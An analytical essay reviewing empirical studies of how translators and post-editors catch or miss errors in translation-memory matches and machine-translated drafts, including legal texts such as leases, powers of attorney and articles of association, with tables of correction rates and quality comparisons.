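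A post-editor can still have too little time to compare the two texts properly. If they have to process *W* words in *h* hours, and the average sentence has *L* words, they have

3,600 × *h* × *L* / *W*

seconds per sentence. The table applies this to a seven-hour day and sentences of 25 words. The daily quotas are illustrative and do not come from agencies' records.

| Words per day | Seconds per sentence |
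|---|---|
| 2,500 | 252 |
| 5,000 | 126 |
| 7,500 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 63 |

The experienced specialists in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study took an average of 82 minutes for 494 words, or about 250 seconds for every 25 words. At that pace they would check roughly 2,500 words in a day and still miss some errors. Good machine output should take less time because it needs fewer corrections than their text did, but reading it takes just as long. A checker who reads 200 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read a 25-word sentence in both languages. A daily quota of 10,000 words leaves 48 seconds for each sentence to compare the two versions, look up anything doubtful and type a correction. Ten minutes spent on *fonds de commerce* would use up the time for more than nine sentences.

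Pay can have the same effect as a quota. One of Künzli's revisers looked at the length of the judicial decision and concluded that it "should actually only take a quarter of an hour". Another, stuck on a term in the same text, worried that "my revising will get much too expensive" and said she would not bill the client for the time. In 2007, agencies usually paid revisers by the hour, but Künzli observed that more and more were switching to paying by the amount of text, at rates closer to those for proofreading in one language. He warned that revisers might quietly switch to proofreading to make a living. A reviser who only proofread the lease would read half as much text and would not see the French *ne*.

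## False entries in translation memories and anchoring

Pay rates can also discourage translators from checking sentences that come from a translation memory, a database of sentences and their earlier translations. The software looks up each sentence of a new document in the memory. If it finds the identical sentence, it offers the stored translation as an exact match, or "100% match". If it finds only a similar sentence, it offers that sentence's translation as a partial match, usually called a fuzzy match, and highlights the differences. The translator can accept, edit or replace the suggestion, and the result goes back into the memory. Agencies may pay less for exact matches, and sometimes pay nothing.

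The 100% means only that the source sentence is identical to one somebody has translated before, perhaps badly. If the post-editor of the lease accepts "The Tenant may assign the lease", the translation memory will offer that sentence as an exact match when the same clause appears in another French lease. Whoever works on that lease will have even less reason to doubt the English, because it looks like a colleague's finished work.

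### Planting errors in a memory

Lynne Bowker tested how translators handle false entries in a 2005 pilot study, *Productivity vs Quality?*. She gave the same text to three groups of students. One group had no translation memory, another had a good one, and the third had one in which Bowker had planted errors without telling the students. Both groups with a memory worked faster than the group without one, but the students with the faulty memory missed some of the errors and produced worse translations. *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators’ Performance* (Zampieri and Vela, 2014) summarises the study as showing that translators under time pressure tend not to be critical enough of a memory's suggestions.

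Ford (2016), in *Can you trust a TM?*, repeated the faulty-memory part of the experiment with 69 master's students in London, who worked into 14 languages, and 30 professional translators in Saudi Arabia, who worked into Arabic. They translated a non-legal text of 14 sentences explaining the difference between subscribing to Microsoft Office and buying it once. Ford set no time limit and did not mention the errors.

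Microsoft had already published the text in all the languages that Ford needed. Ford altered the English instead of putting errors into every translation. In one sentence, "are not automatically updated" became "are automatically updated". Ford then stored the altered English alongside the original translation, which still contained the "not". When participants reached the altered sentence, the software offered them this translation as an exact match. This error is the reverse of the lease error, because the translation has a negation that the source lacks.

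The students submitted 60 usable translations. The professionals worked in pairs, so they produced 15.

| Type of suggestion | Sentences | Correct response | Students | Pairs of professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exact match | 4 | Leave unchanged | 72% | 97% |
| False exact match | 5 | Correct | 60% | 40% |
| Partial match | 3 | Edit | 53% | 76% |

The remaining two sentences had no match. The percentages appear to be shares of sentences, not people, since 34 of 45 partial matches is 76%, but no whole number of pairs out of 15 gives that figure. If so, the professionals corrected 30 of the 75 false exact matches.

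The professionals did badly, but they had first used a translation memory only the day before, in a one-day course, and they treated the task as practice. Ford kept hearing that the quality didn't matter because the files would be deleted anyway. Three of the 15 pairs left the new sentences untranslated, and some files contained stray spaces and formatting errors. When Ford asked about the false matches, some said they had spotted the differences but not changed them, which may or may not be true. Working in pairs could also have made the results worse if each person left the checking to the other. Since the two groups also used different software and mostly worked into different languages, the experiment can't show whether professional experience helps or hurts.

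The students' results are harder to dismiss. They translated all the new sentences, and some rechecked their work at the end, yet they left 40% of the false exact matches uncorrected. Ford had no group working without a memory, but this hardly matters for an error like the extra "not". Almost nobody translating "are automatically updated" from scratch would add a "not", so whoever left it in almost certainly got it from the memory.

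### Carelessness, trust in a label and anchoring

A translator may leave the false "not" in place out of carelessness, but then the rest of their work should be careless too, as it was for several of the Saudi pairs. They may also trust the label, because most exact matches in a well-kept memory are right. A translator in a hurry may see "100%" and move on without comparing the sentences. This is a form of automation bias, although the translator is trusting an unknown colleague as well as the software.

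Or the translator may read both sentences and still think they agree, because the suggestion has influenced how the translator understands the source. This is anchoring in the strict sense. The term is also used more loosely. Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, describes an argument that the first suggestion may limit the range of solutions a translator considers. That could make a translation duller without making it wrong.

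Better pay might reduce carelessness, and hiding the label would remove misplaced trust in it. But neither would necessarily help a careful reviewer who reads the French clause and still interprets it as a permission.

Ford's professionals did much better on partial matches than on exact ones, as we would expect if they trusted the match labels. A partial match comes with a warning that something needs changing, and the software shows where. But the students did slightly worse on partial matches, even though their screens showed the differences. The two types of match also involved different sentences, so differences in how hard the errors were to spot may explain some of the gap.

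In *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation*, Teixeira (2014) had ten professionals translate extracts from a software manual from English into Spanish. One extract came with labelled suggestions from a translation memory and a machine translation system, and another had the suggestions already filled in without labels. Teixeira then asked the translators how they used the labels. One said of exact matches that "when you go fast, you don't even look at it". With a partial match, the same translator changed the one word that differed and ignored the rest of the sentence. Another read machine translations "from A to Z". Software that highlights doubtful words could also lead checkers to ignore the rest of a sentence.

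The labels clearly affected where these translators looked, but they made little difference to the number of errors. Across the ten translators, the reviewers gave an average of 3.4 error points per 100 words to the labelled task and 3.5 to the unlabelled one. A short text that the translators did from scratch scored 4.2, though it always came first and served as a warm-up. Skipping exact matches does little harm when they are right, and Teixeira planted no errors, so the experiment could not show what happens when a match is wrong.

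In *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories* (2009), Guerberof Arenas had eight professionals translate new sentences and edit suggestions from a translation memory and a machine translation system, without telling them which suggestions came from which. According to Zampieri and Vela, partial matches from the memory led to more errors than either machine translation or translating from scratch. Since the suggestions were unlabelled, trust in a label can't explain this result. Perhaps a good translation of a slightly different sentence reads so well that translators easily miss the difference.

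### How to isolate anchoring

A clean test would randomly divide translators of similar skill into three groups and give them all the same French lease. One group translates it from scratch. Another corrects a draft that contains "may assign", with no label. The last corrects the same draft with a label that calls the sentence an exact match. Let *e*₀ be the share of translators who drop the negation when working from scratch, *e*₁ the share who leave the error in the unlabelled draft, and *e*₂ the share who leave it in the labelled one. Then

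effect of the label = *e*₂ − *e*₁

effect of the draft = *e*₁ − *e*₀.

If the shares were 2%, 20% and 40%, the label would account for 20 percentage points and the draft for 18.

Some of those 18 points could still come from post-editors who never looked at the French, which anyone translating from scratch has to read. The researchers would therefore need an eye tracker to see who had read the clause. If post-editors who had read it still left "may assign" unchanged far more often than 2% of the time, anchoring would be the likely reason.

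Nobody seems to have published an experiment with all these parts. Bowker's comparison of groups came close, but the memory displayed its labels, so her results don't separate trust from anchoring. Daems used another part of the design, eye tracking, with students and professionals working from English into Dutch. In *A translation robot for each translator?* (2016), she found that they paid more attention to the target text than to the source when post-editing. Insufficient checking against the source is therefore a serious alternative to anchoring as an explanation for missed errors.

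### The pull of a draft

In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) directly tested whether a suggestion primes translators, drawing their wording towards its own. They hired 48 professionals to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia into Arabic, French or German. Each translated some sentences unaided and post-edited Google Translate's version of the others, with random assignment. The translators did not know where the suggestions came from.

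The final translations were much closer to Google's wording when the translator had seen it. Raters hired online also ranked these post-edited versions higher in all three languages, though the difference was less clear in German. Being drawn towards a good suggestion does no harm. The similarity to Google's wording may not reflect a change of judgment, because a post-editor who finds a phrase acceptable has no reason to retype it.

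*StalePO* (2026) analyzed 24,220 post-edited segments translated from English into Hindi. About 55% of the final versions were closer to the old machine translation that the post-editors had started from than to the output of a newer language model, while 24% were closer to the newer output. Some closeness to the old translation is expected, because post-editors are supposed to keep whatever is right. But if evaluators later use these texts as model answers, a new system that translates a sentence better, in different words, will score worse than one that sounds like the old system.

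In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had fifteen professionals produce Czech translations of English news, technical documentation, an audit document and a lease. For each document, a professional received the output of one of 13 machine translation systems, a human translation, or no draft. The software labelled every draft the same way, as an exact match, and the professionals were told in the instructions that it might come from a person or a machine. Other professionals then reviewed the results and rated each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical).

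The passages translated from scratch had an average error severity of 0.61 per sentence, against 0.51 overall. Zouhar and colleagues found no significant relationship between the quality of the machine translation system and the severity of the errors that remained. If drafts strongly influenced post-editors, worse drafts would probably lead to worse final texts. But most of the systems were of similar quality, so such a relationship would be hard to detect. The reviewers were also checking a text that looked finished, and could have missed errors for the same reasons as the post-editors.

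Some of the texts given to the reviewers were uncorrected output from one of the systems. The reviewers changed this output less than the post-editors had. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, their version scored 0.92 and the post-editors' version 0.80. The reviewers changed the human translation slightly more than the post-editors did, so they were not simply reluctant to edit. They may have assumed that somebody had already corrected the machine's errors. If so, a second check can lose some of its value because the second person believes there was a first. But the reviewers gave the raw output an average severity of 0.83, so they had noticed plenty wrong with it.

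### Bad drafts and bad final texts

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, used drafts whose quality was more evenly spread. They built nine English-to-Spanish systems, each trained on half as much text as the one before, and nine professionals post-edited news stories translated by all of them. Only the worst drafts clearly affected the final text. With drafts from the weakest system, 32 of 135 final sentences fell below the pass mark, compared with 10 of 134 for the sixth-best system. No other pair of systems differed significantly, and the best system led to slightly more failures than the sixth-best.

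Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, found that the effect of a bad draft may depend on who corrects it. They used three commercial systems to translate abstracts of language technology papers from English into French. Sixteen researchers in that field post-edited the drafts, often of their own papers, and so did four people with a background in translation or linguistics ("translators" in the study). The score is 100 minus the penalty points per 100 words of source text, with one point for a minor error, five for a major error and 25 for a critical one.

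On the 24 abstracts that both groups post-edited, the drafts averaged 62, the translators' versions 78 and the researchers' versions 87. The translators' final quality tracked the quality of the draft, and their versions of the weakest system's output scored fairly low. The researchers' versions did not get worse with the weakest system. The counts of individual errors make it possible to work out correction rates:

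| | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Introduced | 33 | 26 |
| Residual errors | 131 | 190 |

There were only four translators, and all the critical errors in the final texts came from a single text by one of them. In a 150-word abstract, one critical error lowers the score by about 17 points, so one bad text could account for much of the pattern.

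If the pattern is real, the likely reason is that the researchers already knew what the French should say. Someone who wrote the paper can compare the draft with what they meant, but a translator who doesn't know the field may not know the right term to compare with the machine's. The translators' errors were not necessarily caused by anchoring. Minder and colleagues had nobody translate the abstracts from scratch, so the translators might have chosen the same wrong terms without a draft. Likewise, some of the revisers who accepted *magistrado* for "magistrate" in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study might well have written it themselves.

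It is unclear whether a reviewer should work out what the French clause means before looking at the English. This ought to help if anchoring causes many of the misses, but in Ipsen and Dam's small study of an advertisement, the revisers who read the source first detected fewer errors of accuracy.

### When a faulty draft still helps

Translators who start from machine output often do at least as well as those who start from scratch. In *Is machine translation ready yet?*, Garcia had trainees translate passages from English into Chinese, either from scratch or by correcting Google Translate's version. Experienced markers, using the criteria of the Australian translators' exam, preferred the corrected machine versions in 33 of 56 cases (59%). If they preferred the from-scratch versions in all the other 23, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in five. The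 result is weak evidence that the machine drafts helped, but it counts against the idea that they did much harm.

In *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) found that 30 postgraduate students produced equally fluent and accurate Chinese translations whether they edited the output of newer translation software or translated from scratch. Daems also found similar overall quality, with post-editing somewhat better at preserving meaning. Neither study used legal texts, but some studies of legal translation have also found gains from post-editing.

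These findings are compatible with Bowker's and Ford's. Suppose that a translator working from scratch gets 5% of sentences wrong, and that a post-editor leaves 40% of the draft's errors, as Ford's students did with the false exact matches. If the draft has errors in a share *q* of its sentences, and the post-editor introduces none, the final text has errors in 0.4*q* of them. Post-editing gives the better text whenever

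0.4*q* < 0.05, or *q* < 12.5%.

If 5% of the sentences in a draft had errors, 2% of those in the final text would, less than half as many as in the translation from scratch. A post-editor could be badly anchored and still produce a more accurate text than someone translating from scratch, because most of the draft is right.

The remaining errors are more likely to be shared, however. Suppose again that 2% of translators would drop the *ne* when working from scratch. If two of them translate the clause independently, the chance that both get it wrong is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If two post-editors start from the same faulty draft and each has a 40% chance of leaving the error, the chance that both leave it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, even if their misses are independent. The tenant would then be allowed to assign the lease in both versions, and a lawyer comparing them would find no discrepancy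 to query. For the few clauses that matter most, it would be safer to have the second person translate from the French without seeing the draft.

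## More fluent machine output and the errors students missed

In Yamada's experiments, Japanese students post-editing machine translations left a larger share of the errors uncorrected when the software was better. Halving the errors in a draft may therefore not halve the errors in the final text. Yamada compared two versions of Google Translate, both now obsolete. The 2014 version was statistical and pieced sentences together from phrases in existing translations. The 2017 version used a neural network trained on whole sentences, and its translations read much more naturally.

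### The same passage in 2014 and 2017

In 2014, 43 students from two universities post-edited the statistical version of the 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, 28 students from another university post-edited the neural version.

| | Statistical, 2014 | Neural, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
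| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Best and worst correction rates | 93% and 41% | 90% and 40% |
| Amount of editing (0 = draft unchanged) | 0.247 | 0.210 |
| Effort, as rated by students (translating from scratch = 100) | 75 | 79 |

If the 2017 students had corrected 77.7% of the ten errors in their draft, they would have left 2.2. Their lower correction rate therefore added about one error per text, while the better draft reduced the number by 4.7. The final text would have had more errors than in 2014 only if the correction rate had fallen below 31%.

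These figures exclude any errors the students introduced. To cancel the gain, the 2017 group would have had to introduce 3.7 more major errors per text than the 2014 group, which is unlikely because the 2017 students changed less of the draft.

Nobody in either group corrected every major error. The best student in 2017 left one, and the best in 2014 left two.

### Errors like the students' own

Yamada thinks the neural errors were harder to correct because they resembled the errors people make. The statistical system often left words untranslated, scrambled the syntax or chose the wrong particle, the small word that marks a noun's role in a Japanese sentence. A student can see that such a sentence is broken without looking at the English. When the students translated another text from scratch, their most common error was mistranslation, at 42% of the total. The neural system made a similar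 mix of errors, though it got more terms wrong, so students checking its output were looking for the kinds of errors they tended to make themselves.

In one sentence of the passage, "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple had failed to deliver a new operating system. Amelio ran Apple at the time and went to NeXT, Jobs's company, for a replacement. The neural system translated this as Amelio having *moved* to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese reads naturally, and executives do change companies, so most students didn't correct it. This one segment, out of 26 in the text, accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left.

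In another sentence, Jobs "was credited in *Toy Story* (1995) as an executive producer". In the neural version, he "became a member" in *Toy Story*. The students edited this sentence more than average, so many of them probably noticed that something was wrong. But some wrote instead that he had invested money, which is also wrong, although Jobs did invest in the company that made the film. Someone checking only the Japanese would have had more reason to question the machine's version than the students'.

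Reading more carefully might have helped students catch the error with "turned to", but it would not have helped a student who didn't know what "credited" means in a film. Yamada blames both errors on the students' limited English, not on post-editing itself. The students averaged about 800 on TOEIC, a standard English test with a maximum of 990, while he cites a report that neural systems could score 900 or more. The software may have been better at English than the students checking it. That would make the experiment more relevant to scalable oversight, where the supervisor is weaker than the system being supervised.

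### Worse checking or harder errors?

The students in 2017 may have been just as good at checking as those in 2014, because a system that avoids the easier errors lowers the correction rate even if the checkers' skill stays the same. Suppose the statistical draft contained ten errors as hard as the neural ones, and the 2014 students also corrected 68% of those. They would then have reached their average of 77.7% by correcting 82% of the other 21 errors.

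The results for individual sentences partly support this. The "turned to" and "credited" sentences caused the most trouble with both systems. But two other sentences that caused trouble in 2014 no longer did in 2017, so the neural system also removed some of the harder errors.

The difference between the two correction rates was not statistically significant. The neural draft had only ten major errors, and the "turned to" and "credited" sentences accounted for about half of those the students left uncorrected. A different passage could easily have given a different rate. The two groups also consisted of different students, none of whom majored in translation. They did the work at home as part of an exam, with a week to finish, so Yamada could not control how long anyone spent.

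The study behind his 85% benchmark gives better evidence that some kinds of errors remain after editing more often than others. In *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, Comparin and Mendes (2017) counted the errors in travel descriptions and customer service emails that Google's software had translated from English into Italian. They counted again after editors at Unbabel, a translation company, had gone through the texts once.

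| Type of error | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fluency errors | 848 | 83 | 90% |
| Verb tense, mood or aspect | 101 | 3 | 97% |
| Capitalization | 52 | 19 | 63% |
| All accuracy errors | 236 | 55 | 77% |
| Wrong choice of word | 165 | 37 | 78% |
| Untranslated words | 27 | 9 | 67% |
| All errors | 1,104 | 170 | 85% |

Accuracy errors made up 21% of all errors before editing and 32% afterwards. If a better system had removed nine-tenths of the fluency errors but none of the accuracy errors, the same editors, working exactly as before, would have corrected about 80% of the remaining errors.

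The 85% figure is a weak basis for a professional standard. The editors were an online community of translators, some texts went through further rounds of editing, and a single annotator marked each error. The figure also measures the fall in the total number of errors, which differs slightly from the correction rate. The software for marking errors allowed only one per expression, so a wrong term could go unmarked until an editor fixed a grammatical error in the same expression. Comparin and Mendes counted no terminology errors in the drafts and 14 in the edited texts.

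An error's visibility does not fully explain whether the editors corrected it. Anyone who reads Italian can see a wrong capital letter, but the editors left more than a third of these errors uncorrected, perhaps because they thought them unimportant.

Clumsy prose can also hide errors of meaning. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Broekkamp and van den Bergh in which students revising texts with many grammatical errors concentrated on the grammar and ignored larger problems. A fluent draft removes that distraction, but it also removes a warning that the text needs work. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could put the same mistranslation into a smooth and a clumsy version of a text and compare how many people correct it, but none of these studies did so.

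### Human sentences presented as machine output

If neural errors resemble human ones, professionals should treat human and machine drafts much the same way. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tested this at an insurance company, using a system trained partly on the company's own texts. Ten in-house translators post-edited documents translated from German. About half the segments came from the machine and half from a professional translator, but the researchers told the post-editors that everything was machine translation.

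| Target language | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |
| All three | 24% | 28% |

The translators edited significantly more of the machine's segments than of the human ones in English and French, while the difference in Italian could easily be due to chance. They also flagged missing content, wrong terms and typographical errors, but none of these was significantly more common in one kind of segment than the other. One translator complained that the neural system had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had actually written.

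However, the translators did not flag mistranslations as a separate category, which Yamada's explanation depends on. Nobody checked whether their edits were right or how many errors they missed. They had 90 minutes for 150 segments, or 36 seconds per segment, and three of the ten translators ran out of time.

### Errors in newer systems' output

Language models have since made the drafts much better. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people mark the errors in the output of many systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 language pairs. The human translation came first or statistically tied for first in only six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

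In English-to-Japanese translations, the annotators marked an average of 1.0 minor and 0.2 major errors per segment of roughly 100 words. The neural draft in Yamada's experiment had about two major errors per 100 words, ten times as many. The comparison is rough because the texts and the definitions of "major" differ. But the 2025 figure is an average over many systems, including weaker ones, and the organisers chose difficult texts. A passage as long as the one about Jobs might now contain one major error or none, and the prevalence effect would make a reviewer most likely to miss an error when errors are this rare.

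Other languages fare worse, with translations into Italian averaging 0.6 major errors per segment and those into Icelandic 1.7. Specialised tests found that the best systems still struggled with technical terms, complex sentences, non-standard language and grammatical gender. The main tests included no legal texts.

The people who mark these errors can also miss some. The annotators for Japanese, who were professional translators or linguists, spent about one second per English word. The experienced legal translation specialists in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study spent about ten, although they also had to correct the text. When several annotators for Japanese rated the same texts, their scores had a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

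Changing the instructions can also change the error count. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations under the usual guidelines and under clearer ones with a better interface, in either order. They marked 2.8 errors per segment under the usual guidelines and 3.5 under the clearer ones. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that raters who look at a translation again find errors that they or others missed the first time. Published error counts for good systems are therefore probably too low, and any correction rate calculated from them would be too high.

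### Checking a language model's draft

In 2025, Shao and colleagues had 30 master's students in China post-edit translations between Chinese and English. The final texts contained fewer errors when the draft came from a language model (ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3) than when it came from DeepL, a dedicated translation system. The language models' drafts may have contained fewer errors to begin with, so this result doesn't show that the students checked them better.

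In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) counted errors before and after editing. Twenty translation students, most with only intermediate German, had 45 minutes to post-edit ChatGPT-4.5's Spanish version of a 127-word German news story about inflation. The students corrected 37 (55%) of the 67 errors recorded in the drafts, left 23 unchanged and replaced seven with a different error.

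The students missed tense errors most often. They left nine of twelve uncorrected, and many of those nine involved the choice between two Spanish past tenses. They also missed seven of 17 wrong terms and three of five errors of meaning. Mihalache and Varela Salinas did not grade the errors by severity, but a wrong past tense in a story about inflation probably misleads fewer readers than a wrong term. In Minder and colleagues' study of research abstracts, terminology errors were common and often among the more severe.

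The 55% comes from only 12 of the 20 students. For the other eight, the researchers recorded no errors at all, not even corrected ones. All 20 had given the same model the same text and prompt, so the eight drafts were unlikely to be flawless when the other 12 averaged 5.6 errors. If the eight drafts had as many errors on average as the rest, the correction rate for the whole class could be anywhere from 33%, if those students fixed none of them, to 73%, if they fixed them all.

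| Study | Checkers | Draft | Errors counted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, 2014 | 43 students | Statistical | Major | 78% |
| Comparin and Mendes | Online editors | Google | All | 85% |
| Yamada, 2017 | 28 students | Neural | Major | 68% |
| Minder and colleagues | 16 researchers | Three commercial systems | All | 72% |
| Minder and colleagues | 4 translators | Three commercial systems | All | 54% |
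| Mihalache and Varela Salinas | 12 students | ChatGPT-4.5 | All | 55% |

The more recent rates are lower, as we would expect if the remaining errors are harder to spot. But the studies used different languages, texts and definitions of an error, and the checkers ranged from students with intermediate German to researchers editing their own papers. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give similar people translations of the same text by successive systems, as Yamada did. No published study appears to have done this with a language model.

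People can apparently still improve on current systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic metric to rank this year's WMT entries. Post-edited translations came first or second in every language pair that included them, while human translations from scratch ranked 13.3 on average. But the metric may simply favour polished text, and human judgments are needed to settle the question. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues found that the system with the best automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse when people judged it.

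When a draft has fewer errors, a reviewer is more likely to introduce more errors than they correct. The 12 students who edited ChatGPT's output introduced 28 new errors by changing text that was already correct. They also missed 30 of the 67 errors in the drafts, so the edited texts still contained 58. Each student introduced 2.3 errors on average and corrected 55% of the existing ones. At those rates, editing a draft with four errors or fewer would have made it worse on average. The 44 professionals in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's study introduced only 0.4 errors each and corrected 63%, so on average they would improve even a draft with a single error.

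## Post-editing of legal texts compared with translating them from scratch

According to the best evidence on legal texts, translators produce more accurate work when they post-edit a machine draft than when they translate from scratch, even though reviewers miss many errors. In *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (2022), Killman and Rodríguez-Castro had 26 translators do both, and the post-edited texts contained over a third fewer errors.

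### Better texts in less time

Each translator translated one English passage into Spanish from scratch and post-edited Google's Spanish translation of another. One passage was a workplace drug and alcohol policy, and the other was an order releasing somebody from custody. Each was about 250 words long and came from the certification exam of the American Translators Association (ATA). The researchers randomly chose which passage each translator would post-edit. The translators had ten years' experience on average, though most worked part-time. They could use any online resource except machine translation.

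An ATA-certified grader marked the texts without knowing which were post-edited. The ATA's scheme gives each error points for its type and severity, so lower scores are better. The budget covered grading for only 22 of the translators. Someone who knew which texts were post-edited marked the other four translators' work, following the grader's earlier decisions.

| Average per text | From scratch | Post-edited | Change | *p* | η² |
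|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA score | 34.7 | 21.9 | −37% | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| Errors | 22.9 | 14.5 | −37% | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Minutes | 67.1 | 56.6 | −16% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Here *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in results that goes with the choice of method. By the usual conventions, the effect on quality is large. The effect on time is medium and falls short of statistical significance at the 5% level. (The paper puts the fall in the score at 47%, but its own averages give 37%.)

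The result surprised most of the translators. Beforehand, only 23% agreed that machine translation could improve quality. Afterwards, 17 of the 26 said the draft had helped them with terms. For example, Google had translated "contempt" (of court) as *desacato* rather than *desprecio* (scorn). When the right term is already in the draft, a post-editor only has to recognise it instead of finding it from scratch.

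The drafts probably helped the weakest translators most, because scores varied much less with post-editing (a standard deviation of 10.9) than with translation from scratch (19.3). Neither experience nor translation credentials made a significant difference. The researchers did not compare people by legal training, which mattered in Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's revision study.

The average post-edited text would still have failed the ATA exam, which passes candidates with 17 error points or fewer. The machine drafts came from Google's statistical system, shortly before the company replaced it.

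### Other languages

*Legal translation trainees' performance in from-scratch translation and post-editing* (Rossato, 2022) found a smaller gain from post-editing. The study analysed 50 Italian translations of an American power of attorney, a document that authorises somebody to act for another person. Students at the University of Padua with little or no experience of legal texts produced the translations. Half of them worked from scratch, and the other half corrected a draft from a combination of neural machine translation systems. The post-edited texts contained 21.8 errors on average, compared with 24.5 in the texts translated from scratch.

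Judging by the individual students' error counts, that gap could be due to chance. But as in the Spanish experiment, the post-edited texts varied less, with 14 to 29 errors each, compared with 9 to 34 in the texts translated from scratch. A draft seems to help weak translators avoid their worst mistakes, though the best translation in Padua was by a student without one.

Killman and Rodríguez-Castro also summarise two sets of older experiments with Google's statistical system, by Garcia and by Şahin and Dungan.

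| Languages | Participants | Better legal text |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 26 translators | Post-edited, by a wide margin |
| English to Italian | 50 students | Post-edited, by a margin that could be chance |
| English and Chinese | Garcia's participants | Post-edited, in three tests |
| English and Turkish | Şahin and Dungan's participants | From scratch, by a small margin |

Turkish is the only exception, and that result came from a system that is now obsolete. None of these comparisons used a language model, so a law firm could probably get a better draft today than they suggest. They also provide little evidence about how well people would check that draft.

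### Fewer errors, but just as serious

Post-editing reduced the number of errors in both the Spanish and the Italian experiment, but the average error was no less serious. Dividing the ATA scores by the number of errors gives 1.5 points per error for both methods. In Padua, Rossato called an error critical if readers could not recover the meaning and the translation failed in its purpose. Critical errors made up about 24% of the total in both groups, or 5.3 per post-edited text and 6.0 per text translated from scratch.

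The Spanish errors that Killman and Rodríguez-Castro describe would probably not have changed anyone's rights. Some post-editors kept *se dará por terminado* for an employee who "shall be terminated", which sounds like ending a contract rather than dismissing a person. Two of the fastest left the employer as *compañía* in one place and *empresa* in others, as in the draft. A Spanish reader could work out what both passages meant. But the paper gives only examples, and some of the other errors may have been worse.

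The errors in the power of attorney were more dangerous. In it, a company's directors authorise agents to do everything necessary "in and about the premises", which here means the matters described earlier in the document. The machine draft used *premesse*, which is roughly right. More than half of the post-editors replaced it, most often with a word for offices or rooms. Read literally, their versions limit the agents' powers to the company's buildings, although the document concerns an annual report for the US financial regulator. Seventeen post-editors got this phrase wrong, compared with 11 of the students who had no draft.

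Students in both groups also dropped "cause to be done" from the directors' promise to confirm whatever the agents "may lawfully do or cause to be done". Without this phrase, the directors no longer clearly approve what the agents get other people to do. The draft had translated the phrase correctly, though informally, but five post-editors deleted it, perhaps because it looked redundant.

The draft also prevented serious errors. Students working from scratch completely lost the meaning of that same promise nine times, and in one version the agents could lawfully sue. No post-editor made such a serious error there, because the draft had the overall meaning right. The totals of critical errors were similar even though the draft prevented some, because students who post-edited it introduced others by changing passages that were already right or nearly so.

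### Company terms that students accepted

In *MT and Legal Translation*, Cunha (2023) counted what happened to each error in a DeepL draft. Twenty students in Porto post-edited the draft, an English translation of part of the articles of association of EDP, a Portuguese energy company. English was a foreign language for most of the students, and they had no time limit. The table gives five of the errors.

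| DeepL's draft | Recommended correction | Left unchanged | Corrected | Changed but still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple resolution | ordinary resolution | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| agencies | branches | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| head office | registered office | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| participations | participating interests | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| *sociedade anónima* (untranslated) | (public) limited liability company | 0 | 17 | 3 |

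All 20 students noticed the Portuguese words in the English text, and 17 dealt with them correctly. The draft also contained eight expressions that DeepL had mistranslated or translated too loosely, including the first four in the table. Across the 20 students, that gave 160 chances to correct an error, and they corrected 14 (9%).

Some of these errors matter more than others. An English lawyer would probably guess that a "simple resolution" is an ordinary one, which needs a simple majority. But "agencies" could suggest separate businesses that act for the company, whereas a branch is part of it. A company's registered office is its official address for legal documents, and its head office may be somewhere else. DeepL had used "registered office" elsewhere in the same extract, so a student who checked the draft for consistency had a good chance of catching that error.

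Only one of the two classes had taken a course in post-editing. That class did slightly better on terminology, but its students were also older and more experienced, so the course may not be the reason.

### A divorce judgment in Polish

In *Quality and usability of free online machine translation tools*, Ziobro (2026) used more recent software, the free versions of DeepL and ChatGPT, each of which translated parts of an American divorce judgment into Polish. Six sworn translators, whom the Polish state authorises to make official translations, then corrected the drafts and classified the errors, with three working on each half of the text.

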